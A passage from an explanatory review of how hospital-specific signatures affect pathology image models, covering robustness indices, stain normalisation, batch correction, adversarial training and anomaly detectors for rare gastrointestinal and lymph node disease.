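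Correcting the colours didn't remove the signature. The average AUROC stayed above 85% with every method the team tried, including conversion to greyscale, which usually lowered it the most. Hospitals also differed in texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together, and colour correction had little effect on that. Fixation, scanning and image compression can all leave traces in the texture.

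A model can use the signature as a shortcut. Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 clinical and genetic features, first with slides from the same hospitals in the training and test sets, then with no hospital in both. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable in the first test, 20 were not in the second. For ancestry in breast cancer, the AUROC fell from 79.8% to 50.7%, so the first model had probably recognised hospitals that treat different populations. Performance at telling lobular from ductal breast cancer barely changed, as one would expect if the models relied on the shape and arrangement of the cells.

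### Twenty foundation models and one index

Pathology foundation models learn from far more slides than Howard's networks did, but their features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. Most are trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no diagnoses and rewards a network for capturing any recurring structure in the images. PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in June 2026, tests 20 models on about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes fixed feature vectors as input, and it identified the correct hospital for 88% to 98% of patches, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that did part of the work.

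A probe can succeed even if the hospital has only a small influence on the features. PathoROB's robustness index therefore compares the influence of the hospital with that of the tissue. For each patch, the software finds the *k* patches with the most similar feature vectors and counts two kinds of neighbour:

- SO, which show the same tissue class but come from another hospital.
- OS, which show another tissue class but come from the same hospital.

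It ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither, adds up the counts over all patches and computes

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose a tumour patch from Utrecht has 11 neighbours: eight tumour patches from Utrecht, two tumour patches from Nijmegen and one normal patch from Utrecht. The eight that match it in both tissue and hospital don't count, which leaves two SO neighbours and one OS neighbour. For this patch alone, the index would be 2/3, or 0.67. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours match by tissue, and 0 means that they all match by hospital.

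In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Larger models trained on more varied slides did best, along with models trained on images and text together. These scores aren't comparable with those in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), which introduced the index in a different form. That version divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital, so it can exceed 1. Only one of the ten models tested, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The paper also found that when a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 misclassified a patch, the closest neighbours from the wrongly predicted class came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

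Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the newer index. On Camelyon, the lymph node slides from five Dutch centres, most close neighbours match in both tissue and hospital. Only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted. Their alternative finds the five nearest neighbours of each kind, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

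margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

A positive margin means that an image is closer to images of the same tissue from another hospital than to images of different tissue from its own hospital. The table shows four of the 20 pathology models and one general-purpose network trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracies are for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Model | Tumour or normal, accuracy (%) | Hospital, accuracy (%) | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or less (%) |
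|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

The hospital dominates Hibou-L's features, yet the model separates tumour from normal tissue almost as well as Virchow2. Measuring accuracy only within known hospitals therefore does not reveal this problem. The network trained on photographs had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, so training on slides can strengthen the hospital signal as well as the tissue signal.

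### What the margins mean for a distance score

These margins are a problem for a nearest-neighbour detector. A detector trained only on normal lymph node from one hospital should accept normal lymph node from a second hospital and flag tumours from the first. With Hibou-L features, the median margin is −0.44, so for a typical patch, different tissue from the same hospital is only 0.39 times as far away as the same tissue from another hospital. A threshold loose enough to accept normal tissue from the second hospital would also accept tumours from the first.

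With Virchow2, different tissue is typically 1.5 times as far away as the same tissue from another hospital, which leaves room for a threshold between them. For about 13% of patches, though, the hospital affects the distance at least as much as the tissue does. This estimate applies to plain distances between feature vectors. As the two-axis example showed, a Mahalanobis score can give less weight to differences between hospitals if the training data come from many laboratories.

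The margins also shrink when the tissue classes are more alike. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce one vector per slide on prostate biopsies from two centres. One model had a positive median margin when the classes were broad, but none did when the classes were six grades of disease. However, the two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways. A detector of rare tumours has to make similarly fine distinctions, so an index computed on tumour and normal tissue probably makes the detector look better than it is.

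### Stain normalisation, worked through for one pixel

Stain normalisation recolours every image to resemble one reference slide. It starts from the fact that dye absorbs light multiplicatively. If one layer of dye lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the software converts each colour channel to an optical density:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

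Here I is the pixel's brightness and I₀ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255. A purple pixel with red, green and blue values of (101, 61, 162) has optical densities of about (0.40, 0.62, 0.20).

The method treats these densities as a sum of two stains. Each stain has a vector that describes how strongly it absorbs red, green and blue light. Suppose the vectors for this slide are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. The amounts that best fit the pixel are about 0.6 of haematoxylin and 0.2 of eosin:

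0.6 × (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) + 0.2 × (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) ≈ (0.40, 0.62, 0.20)

The software keeps the two stain amounts but replaces the vectors with those of the reference slide, say (0.56, 0.72, 0.41) and (0.22, 0.80, 0.56). The new densities are (0.38, 0.59, 0.36), which convert back to a pixel of about (106, 65, 112). The nucleus is now a duller, redder purple, as it might have looked in the reference laboratory. The widely used Macenko method estimates the two vectors from the slide's own pixels, and common versions also rescale the stain amounts.

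This procedure changes each pixel separately, so it can't sharpen a blurred scan or undo the effects of fixation on texture. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024) studied colon and stomach cancers from TCGA in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*. They found that Macenko normalisation barely affected how well a model could identify the hospital a slide came from. With one feature extractor on colon slides, the AUROC was 95.5% before normalisation and 96.0% after.

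### Colour augmentation and matched slides

Colour augmentation varies the training images and leaves new slides unchanged. The software separates an image into its two stains, randomly changes their amounts or vectors, and recombines them under the same label. A network trained on tumours in many shades is less likely to rely on any one shade. The sarcoma study *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* reports a similar benefit from real variation. Several foundation models performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

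Augmentation only changes a network during training, so a hospital with a finished foundation model has to fine-tune the model to benefit from it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the features.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched slides instead. Its training images show 46 types of human tissue, stained with ten H&E protocols and scanned on five machines. The method, SPECTRA, trains the network to give similar vectors to two images of the same spot in the tissue, each made with a different combination of stain and scanner. It also pushes the first image's vector away from those of other spots imaged with the second combination.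 Because these other images have the same stain and scanner as the correct match, the network can't find the match from colour alone.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, including Phikon-v2, whose index rose from 0.470 to 0.836. These gains may be slightly overstated because the team used the same index to decide when to stop training. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's lymph node features clustered partly by hospital and not by whether a patch contained tumour. Afterwards they clustered largely by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, although the fine-tuning used no data from any of the five hospitals.

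### Batch correction

Batch correction leaves both the images and the network alone and adjusts the feature vectors. ComBat, a method from gene expression research, assumes that each hospital shifts and stretches every feature by a fixed amount. If α is the feature's overall average, γ is the hospital's shift and δ is its stretch, then

corrected value = (original value − α − γ) / δ + α

Suppose a feature averages 5 overall, and one hospital shifts its values by 2 and stretches their spread by a factor of 1.5. ComBat would correct a value of 10 from that hospital to (10 − 5 − 2) / 1.5 + 5, or 7. It estimates the shifts and stretches from the data and moderates noisy estimates by combining information across features.

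Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to features from three networks. In five of six combinations of network and cancer, a model could no longer identify the hospital better than chance. The AUROC on colon slides fell to 50.6% for the extractor that had still scored 96% after normalisation. The exception was colon cancer with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, where the AUROC was still 88.7%. Murchan and colleagues suggest that the hospital affected combinations of features in that network, which ComBat can't correct because it adjusts each feature separately.

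Removing the signal from one collection doesn't guarantee correct predictions in another. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction and still found drops in performance between medical centres. ComBat also requires a hospital label for each slide and enough slides from that hospital to estimate its shift, so it can't correct a single consultation slide from an unknown laboratory.

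### Adversarial training and thirty algorithms compared

Adversarial training tries to prevent the network from learning the signature in the first place. The network feeds two classifiers, one for the diagnosis and one for the hospital. The hospital classifier learns in the usual way. A gradient reversal layer then flips the sign of its training signal before the signal reaches the shared network, so the network changes in whatever way makes the hospital harder to recognise. In effect the network minimises

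diagnosis error − λ × hospital error

where λ sets how strongly the hospital counts. If λ is too high, the network may discard features that the diagnosis needs.

Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, compared 30 ways of preparing a classifier for unfamiliar data. They tested them on classifying lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals, identifying dividing cells in five tumour types, and detecting tumours in four cancers. Each time, they trained the classifier without one hospital or tumour type and then tested it on the one left out. These are the average F1 scores, in per cent, for the methods most relevant here.

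| Method | Lymph nodes, new hospital | Dividing cells, new tumour type | Tumour detection, new cancer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on pathology slides | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Macenko normalisation | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, conditional version | 90.9 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
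| Adversarial, standard version | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

Stain augmentation worked best among the remedies aimed at colour. Pretraining did best overall, but its lead on tumour detection is partly an artefact, because the pretraining and test slides both came from TCGA.

The lymph node column comes closest to testing a change of laboratory alone, and there both normalisation and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training. Every hospital contributed equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a link between hospital and diagnosis can't explain the lower scores. With only 1% of the lymph node data, however, normalisation raised the score from 85.8% to 90.3%. A large, varied training set is probably enough to make a network ignore most stain differences.

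All these scores come from classifiers whose possible labels include the correct one for every patch. A network can learn to classify a known tumour consistently across stain shades and still give an unseen tumour type features similar to those of normal tissue.

### SOoD and an extra tissue type in a new dataset

In *SOoD*, Bozorgtabar, Vray and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy for acquisition shift directly on novelty detection. They used two public sets of colorectal patches that differ visibly. Both contain seven broad tissue types, including tumour, fat and normal mucosa. Only the second contains complex stroma (connective tissue with scattered tumour or immune cells), which they used as the unseen type.

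SOoD works in three steps:

1. An image translation network recolours patches from the first dataset in the style of the second. The main network then learns to assign the original, a heavily distorted copy and the recoloured copy to the same cluster, without any tissue labels.
2. The network continues training on unlabelled patches from the second dataset. It selects those it can already assign to a cluster with confidence and makes its assignments more certain.
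3. For each new patch, the software finds the ten most similar training patches from the second dataset. The lower their average similarity, the more unfamiliar the patch.

The table shows the AUROC for separating complex stroma from the seven known types, with every test patch drawn from the second dataset. SimCLR is a standard self-supervised method with no specific defence against style changes.

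| Training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, first dataset only | 72.8 |
| SimCLR, second dataset only | 87.1 |
| SimCLR, both datasets | 88.8 |
| SOoD, first step only | 88.4 |
| SOoD, first step with random colour changes instead of recolouring | 82.4 |
| SOoD, complete | 92.8 |

The comparison is fairer than many others because known and unseen tissue came from the same dataset, so a model couldn't separate them by recognising their source. Recolouring towards the new dataset also worked better than random colour changes. But the largest gain in the table, 14 points, came from training SimCLR on the second dataset instead of the first. SOoD's own techniques added four points to SimCLR's result with both datasets.

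Before the test began, the detector had already trained on 3,500 patches from the second dataset, and it compared each test patch with them. The experiment therefore shows how well SOoD finds unseen tissue after adapting to a laboratory, but not how it would perform on the first slides from a new one.

The adaptation also relied on information that a hospital might not have. Bozorgtabar and colleagues excluded complex stroma from the 3,500 patches, which requires someone to know which patches show it. An ordinary unlabelled collection could include some. Because the score averages over ten neighbours, ten similar patches of an unseen tumour in the collection could be enough to make the next one look familiar. The team also used the distribution of unknown samples to choose the confidence cut-off in the second step.

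After the second step adapted the network, a Mahalanobis score on the same features rose from 79.1% to 92.4%, nearly matching SOoD's own distance score. The maximum softmax probability improved from 68.8% to 83.7% but remained about nine points behind. Adapting the features helped all three scores, though the test covered one withheld tissue type and 879 patches.

### PatchLens and the slide as a nuisance

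*PatchLens* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from Duke University, uses adversarial training in a detector of abnormal tissue. The data are 2,039 gastrointestinal slides from Duke's hospital in eight diagnostic categories, including normal tissue. The detector takes feature vectors from UNI2-h, whose median margin on the Camelyon lymph nodes was barely above zero. An encoder trained with gradient reversal then suppresses the signal that identifies the individual slide.

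Separate decoders, one for each disease context, then reconstruct the features of every patch. PatchLens converts the reconstruction errors to standard scores by comparing them with the errors on validation slides. It combines these scores by Stouffer's method, which divides their sum by the square root of their number. For example, scores of 1.5 and 2.5 give 4 / √2, or about 2.8. The combined score performed comparably to supervised models and highlighted cancerous mucosa and intestinal metaplasia, in which one type of lining replaces another.

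Suppressing slide identity avoids the need for slides from several hospitals, but it could also remove signs of disease. Each slide belongs to one diagnostic category, so any feature that reveals the disease also narrows down which slide a patch came from. An encoder that removed all information about the slide would have to remove those features too. PatchLens still finds cancer, so its encoder evidently keeps some of them. Li's slides all came from one hospital, and the PatchLens decoders were trained on the diseases in question, so the results don't show how PatchLens would perform on slides from a new laboratory or on a disease outside the eight categories.

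### When the correction removes the disease

Removing differences between hospitals carries the same risk. If one hospital sends only adenocarcinomas and another only squamous carcinomas, a method that removes the difference between the hospitals also removes the difference between the cancers. TCGA comes close to this extreme across cancer types, because each of its tissue source site codes stands for one combination of institution and cancer.

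A detector can have the problem even when its training data are balanced. In a simplified example, known tissue from the training hospitals averages 0 on some feature, a new hospital adds 3, and an unseen tumour adds another 4. Batch correction subtracts the new hospital's average.

| Share of new hospital's slides with the tumour | Average subtracted | Known tissue after correction | Unseen tumour after correction |
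|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

At 5%, the correction removes the false alarm and keeps the tumour far from the training data. At 50%, known tissue and tumour are equally far from the training data, so no distance threshold can separate them. A specialist centre that mostly receives rare tumours would be the worst place to use such a correction. ComBat can protect differences that users specify in advance, which excludes diseases they don't expect.

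The evidence from Murchan and colleagues is mixed. ComBat left the AUROC for microsatellite instability in colon cancer at 67%, which they take as a sign that it preserves biology. But microsatellite instability wasn't significantly associated with the hospital, so this result doesn't show whether ComBat preserves biology that varies between hospitals. Mutations in *TP53* are a better test because their frequency did vary, and they remained as predictable as before (AUROC 68.6% and 68.0%). For mutations in *RNF43*, the AUROC fell from 64.2% to 53.8%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Murchan and colleagues attribute such declines to models that had relied on the hospital, but a correction that removed real signs of the mutation would also lower the AUROC.

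Matched slides avoid this ambiguity because every tissue appears with every stain and scanner, so differences between scanners don't reflect differences in disease. SPECTRA's fine-tuning mostly preserved or improved performance on other tasks, which suggests it didn't discard much useful information about tissue. Its matching test used new stains and scanners but the same tissue as in training, so a test on held-out classes is still needed.

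Colour can also be part of the diagnosis. Melanin, the brown pigment in many melanomas, is neither haematoxylin nor eosin, but a method that allows only those two stains has to represent it as a mixture of them. With the vectors from the earlier example, the best fit to a brown pixel of (128, 81, 32) is 0.81 of haematoxylin and no eosin. Normalisation turns the pixel into (90, 67, 119), a purple close to that of the nucleus. Howard and colleagues also expect greyscale conversion to discard some relevant biology.

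Two results are evidence against a general loss of disease signal. In the benchmark of 30 algorithms, normalisation raised the F1 score for finding tumours in a new cancer type from 77.6% to 86.2%, and SOoD's recolouring improved the detection of complex stroma. But pathologists recognise those tissues mainly by their cells and structure, so we can't infer much about pigment from either result. About two-thirds of the brown pixel's optical density, measured by vector length, doesn't fit the two stains. Normalisation discards this remainder, although a detector could use it as a warning.

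## Can a model trained only on common findings detect rare disease?

A model trained only on common findings can largely detect rare disease in stomach and colon biopsies. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, a detector trained without examples of the target diseases distinguished slides of rare disease from slides of common findings with an AUROC of 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. It missed some subtle conditions, and its results on slides from Munich don't show how many false alarms it would raise at a new laboratory.

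Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary tissue looks like and flag departures from it, so they need no labelled examples of the diseases they are meant to detect. Some learn to distinguish ordinary tissue from substitutes for diseased tissue, such as tissue from other organs. Others learn to reconstruct images of ordinary tissue, then measure the error when they reconstruct a new patch.

### Ten common findings and a long tail

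Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) observed in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* that ten findings, such as chronic gastritis, hyperplastic polyps and normal tissue, make up about 90% of routine stomach and colon biopsies. The remaining 10% covered 56 diseases, including lymphomas, sarcomas and metastases from other organs. Many were so rare that the hospital had only one slide of each.

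The Charité collection contained 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 of rare ones, 100 from each organ. Findings counted as rare if they were rare among biopsies, so 23 of the 100 rare colon slides showed colorectal adenocarcinoma, even though it is a common cancer.

The team also left one common finding, low-grade adenomas, out of training. These benign growths can progress to cancer, and they shade gradually into the high-grade adenomas that the detector had to catch. The low-grade adenomas still received low anomaly scores, because a single patch of one looks much like the deep glands of normal colon. That suited the team, but for the same reason the detector would miss an unseen tumour that resembled normal glands.

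### Other organs as stand-ins

The best detector used outlier exposure, which trains a network to separate ordinary images from a large set of stand-ins for unusual ones. The colon detector used patches of common colon findings as the ordinary images. Its stand-ins were patches from the prostate, kidney, liver, lung, breast, small intestine and other organs, plus common stomach findings. The stomach detector reversed the roles of the colon and stomach.

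The network outputs *p*, its estimated probability that a patch is a stand-in. Training minimises the following loss:

loss = −log(1 − p) for a common finding

loss = −log p for a stand-in

For a new patch, *p* is the anomaly score. A colon lymphoma is neither a common colon finding nor a stand-in, so the loss does not determine its score. The method depends on the network learning a description of ordinary colon narrow enough to exclude the lymphoma.

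The team drew half of the stand-ins from the digestive tract because close stand-ins force the network to learn finer distinctions. Muscle and connective tissue look similar in many organs, so the team also removed stand-in patches that closely resembled common findings.

A slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches. The earlier example slide, with 15 stray bowel patches among 1,500, would score 0.18, compared with 0.10 without them. A small lesion therefore raises the score only a little, but biopsies are small, so a lesion often fills much of the sample.

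### What the detector found and missed

Malignant tumours had the highest AUROCs of any disease group in both organs, even though they ranged from carcinomas to melanomas. The weakest results were for pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration of the colon lining, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection visible only as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface. Dippel and colleagues also list collagenous and lymphocytic colitis as hard to detect. Pathologists usually need special stains for both types of colitis and for spirochaetosis.

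Colour processing may have contributed to the failure on pseudomelanosis, though the team didn't test this. They normalised every patch's stain, randomly varied its colours and turned some training patches grey, which could hide a diagnostic colour such as that of melanin.

To estimate how much work the detector could save, they set thresholds that caught a chosen share of the rare slides and calculated the percentage of common biopsies that fell below each threshold.

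| Rare slides caught | Stomach biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared | Colon, excluding pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.2 | 4.2 | 22.3 |
| 99 | 51.9 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| 95 | 72.9 | 38.2 | 85.2 |

Pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis account for only six colon slides, but including them reduces the share of slides cleared at full sensitivity from 22.3% to 4.2%, because one unusual disease with low scores can determine the threshold for all the others.

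A hospital that automatically diagnosed up to a third of its biopsies with common findings would still risk missing a rare disease, although Dippel and colleagues suggest it could avoid that risk. Their threshold for 100% sensitivity is just below the lowest score among 100 rare slides, so about 1 in 101 new rare slides from the same mix would fall below it. The risk could be much higher for a disease outside the 56 diseases in that mix.

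The age of the slides is another concern. All the common slides came from routine work in 2020 and 2021, but 74 of the 200 rare ones came from archives going back to 2000. A detector that responded to old or faded stain would therefore have gained some credit for finding disease. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the team's heatmaps mark diseased areas within a slide. Separate AUROCs for recent and archived slides would show how much slide age contributed.

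Blurred areas, pen marks and other artefacts also raised the scores. Their patch AUROCs were 75.6% in the stomach and 80.9% in the colon, compared with 91.4% and 90.5% for diseased areas. This means an artefact scored higher than ordinary tissue in at least three of every four pairs. The team concludes that artefacts had no major influence on the results, but they would matter in a laboratory with many spoiled slides.

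### From Berlin to Munich

The team then applied the Berlin models, without retraining, to 192 stomach and 157 colon slides from the LMU hospital in Munich, which used a different make of scanner. The AUROC for the stomach was 94.5%, almost the same as in Berlin. For the colon it was 85.9%, about five points lower than in Berlin.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the laboratory, because the two hospitals supplied different mixes of cases. Malignant tumours, the easiest group to detect, made up 86% of the rare stomach slides in Munich but only 60% in Berlin. Low-grade adenomas, which the models had not trained on, made up 56% of the common colon slides in Munich and 32% in Berlin. The mix therefore probably made the stomach test easier in Munich and the colon test harder. The team also excluded Munich slides with pronounced tears typical of that laboratory, although a working hospital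 would still have to process such slides.

Together, the two hospitals fill all four cells of the tissue and laboratory table, and several of the same diseases appear in both, so the collection is better suited than MIDOG to separating the effect of new tissue from that of a new laboratory. But both Munich AUROCs compare rare Munich slides with common Munich slides, so they can't show whether a shift raises every Munich score above the Berlin threshold. A test for that shift, comparing common findings from Munich with rare diseases from Berlin, is missing.

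### Which stand-ins and colour changes helped

The choice of stand-ins mattered more than network design. A small network trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained pathology model, but replacing the stand-in tissue with everyday photographs made the colon detector almost useless. The table shows slide-level AUROCs (%) on the Berlin slides, from a single split of the data.

| Stand-ins | Colon | Stomach |
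|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 52.2 | 75.2 |
| Seven cancers from TCGA | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| Kidney | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| Breast | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Mixed organs from the Charité | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| Small intestine | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| Stomach for the colon detector, colon for the stomach detector | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| All Charité tissue | 91.5 | 94.4 |

A network can tell a photograph of a dog from a biopsy without learning anything about colon glands. TCGA slides are a better source, but a network can still take a shortcut by recognising other laboratories' staining. Slides from the Charité's own laboratory make this shortcut harder. They also cover more kinds of tissue than the TCGA set, which is mostly cancer, so the improvement doesn't come from staining alone.

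The colon detector did just as well when its only stand-ins were common stomach findings, which contain no cancer (second-last row). Its performance therefore did not depend on learning what cancer looks like from the diseased tissue of other organs in the full stand-in set. The stomach detector lost more than three points with colon tissue alone, so variety still helped there.

Altering colours during training had little effect in Berlin but a clear effect in Munich. For the last row below, the model was trained with the strong colour changes but scored each new patch only once. The other rows average the scores of ten randomly altered copies of each patch. All figures are slide AUROCs in per cent.

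| Treatment of patches | Berlin stomach | Berlin colon | Munich stomach | Munich colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 95.8 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Weaker changes | 95.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.6 |
| Strong changes | 94.4 | 91.5 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| Strong changes, each new patch scored once | 94.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 82.2 |

A team that tested only in Berlin would have chosen crops alone for the stomach, which did worse in Munich. Averaging over ten copies added 5.5 points there without retraining, but it takes ten times as many runs.

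Dippel and colleagues also call stain normalisation critical for new hospitals. They used it in all these comparisons, so the experiments can't show how much it helped.

In the study, about 100 slides of common findings were enough to train a detector, and using ten times as many added little. This makes the approach practical for other organs, provided a laboratory can also supply suitable stand-ins.

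### Redrawing tissue without the disease

Reconstruction methods need no stand-ins. An autoencoder, the simplest type, squeezes a patch through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. If it has practised only on ordinary tissue, it should rebuild a tumour badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixel values *x* and the rebuilt values *x̂*:

score = (1/n) Σ (x − x̂)²

The width of the narrow layer is a compromise. A very narrow layer blurs everything, including ordinary nuclei, while a wider one may reproduce the tumour so accurately that it gets a low score. On the Berlin biopsies, a simple autoencoder reached slide AUROCs of 63.7% for the stomach and 65.6% for the colon. In Munich it scored about 55% for both organs, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

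Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce sharper images. One network generates artificial patches while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. To score a new patch, the software can find the generator's closest match and measure the difference between the two.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The version called AnoDDPM scores a patch in three steps:

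1. The software mixes the patch with random noise, so that noisy patch = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise. When *a* is close to 1, the patch stays almost clean, and when it is close to 0, almost nothing of the patch is left.
2. A network that has practised on ordinary tissue gradually removes the noise.
3. The software compares the cleaned patch with the original.

Noise hides details such as the shape of a nucleus, and the network fills them in from what it has learned. In a lymph node, it might turn large tumour cells into small, dark immune cells, and the difference from the original image would then reveal the tumour. Linmans, Raya and colleagues (2024) observed AnoDDPM replacing abnormal tissue with more benign-looking tissue in *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*.

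The amount of noise matters in the same way as the width of the autoencoder's narrow layer. If too little is added, the outline of the tumour cells survives and the network restores them. Too much noise may cause the network to generate a different arrangement of ordinary cells, so healthy patches also differ from their originals.

AnoDDPM reached AUROCs of up to 94.1% and 86.9% in two patch-level tests, and did better than the other unsupervised methods in the comparison. A hospital might not reach these figures, because it would have to choose the noise level without knowing which disease will appear. Linmans and colleagues also report that AnoDDPM, which needs no labelled examples of the disease, still performs much worse than networks trained on them.

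### Do feature vectors make reconstruction obsolete?

Kahya and colleagues cite a paper by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues with the subtitle "Do foundation models bring the end to reconstruction-based approaches?" On the Berlin biopsies, feature vectors outperformed the simple autoencoder. CTransPath, a pathology model pretrained on 32 types of cancer, reached 95.1% for the stomach and 90.4% for the colon with a nearest-neighbour score. In the single-split comparison, it slightly outperformed outlier exposure on the stomach and nearly matched it on the colon.

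The same nearest-neighbour score reached only 73.9% and 66.4% with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so most of the advantage over the autoencoder came from pretraining on pathology slides. The Berlin team didn't compare the method with AnoDDPM on these biopsies, which would be a harder test.

The broadest comparison is by Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, who tested 23 methods. Their real tissue comprised human lymph nodes with breast cancer metastases, colon biopsies from patients with Crohn's disease, and diseased glomeruli (the kidney's filtering units) from mice. Besides reconstruction, they covered feature-distribution methods, which include distance scores, normalizing flows like the one in PICTURE, and two other families:

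- Distillation trains a student network to copy a teacher network on normal tissue, then treats disagreement between them as a warning.
- Synthetic-anomaly methods make artificial defects by altering normal images and train a network to spot them.

A detector's performance can change considerably as training continues, so it matters when training stops. A hospital looking for an unknown disease has no examples of it to guide that choice. The table shows the average published AUROC on real tissue by family, as a percentage, first with the stopping point chosen using diseased examples, then using only normal tissue.

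| Family | Methods | Chosen with diseased examples | Chosen with normal tissue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution | 6 | 73 | 71 |
| Normalizing flow | 3 | 70 | 67 |
| Distillation | 5 | 68 | 62 |
| Reconstruction | 8 | 64 | 57 |
| Synthetic anomalies | 1 | 61 | 54 |

Feature-distribution methods scored highest in both columns and dropped least without diseased examples, partly because four of the six gave the same result at every stopping point. Reconstruction methods lost seven points, which left them close to guessing. One of them, IGD, fell from 82% to 65%, so a result obtained with diseased examples can badly overstate what a hospital would get.

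The best single method was PANDA, which starts from a pretrained network and adjusts it so that normal tissue forms a tighter cluster. It averaged 88% with diseased examples and 87% without them. The Berlin team applied the same kind of adjustment to CTransPath and found no significant improvement at slide level, perhaps because the model's pathology features were already good.

No method was best on every dataset. On the lymph nodes, a distillation method called STFPM reached only 27% even with diseased examples to guide it, so it usually scored metastases as more normal than healthy tissue. The benchmark used default settings for every dataset and resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so its rankings are better evidence about families of methods than about individual ones. It didn't include outlier exposure, and it covered diseases with plenty of test examples rather than many rare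 ones.

### When the disease looks simpler than healthy tissue

Anomaly detectors can fail because some kinds of ordinary tissue are harder to learn than others. Cui and colleagues showed this by adding artificial circles to normal tissue, densely in one group of images and sparsely in the other. When the dense images counted as normal, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 79% on large patches. When the team swapped the groups, the average fell to 55%.

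The normalizing flow FastFlow fell from 100% to 3% after the swap, which means it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. It probably gave sparse images low anomaly scores whether or not it had trained on them, because they contain less to model. The large-patch test had only 16 images in each group, but the reversal is too extreme to be chance. Diseased tissue that is emptier or more uniform than usual might similarly get a lower anomaly score than healthy tissue.

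Patch size also affects how well a detector works. Averaged over all methods, small patches were better for mouse glomeruli (AUROC 65% vs. 61%), while large patches were better for Crohn's disease (77% vs. 64%), which can disturb the arrangement of glands over a wide area. The Berlin detector also had difficulty with this kind of change in some inflamed colons, and Dippel and colleagues suggest combining several magnifications.

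### Lymph nodes from another organ and hospital

Unlike these benchmark tests, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the laboratory in *Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection in Pathology*. They trained detectors on 643 normal lymph node slides from patients in South Korea and tested them on Camelyon16, the Dutch collection. The training nodes came from near the stomach and the Dutch ones from breast cancer patients, so the part of the body changed along with the hospital.

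The table shows slide-level AUROCs (%) for separating normal nodes from nodes with metastases, with each slide scored by its highest-scoring patch. The last column is the time to score one patch, in milliseconds.

| Method | Family | Korean stomach nodes | Dutch breast nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ano-NAViLa | Vision-language | 99.7 | 85.9 | 3.6 |
| STFPM | Distillation | 97.8 | 71.6 | 14.8 |
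| CFA | Feature distribution | 96.7 | 70.0 | 8.6 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 93.0 | 69.9 | 26.2 |
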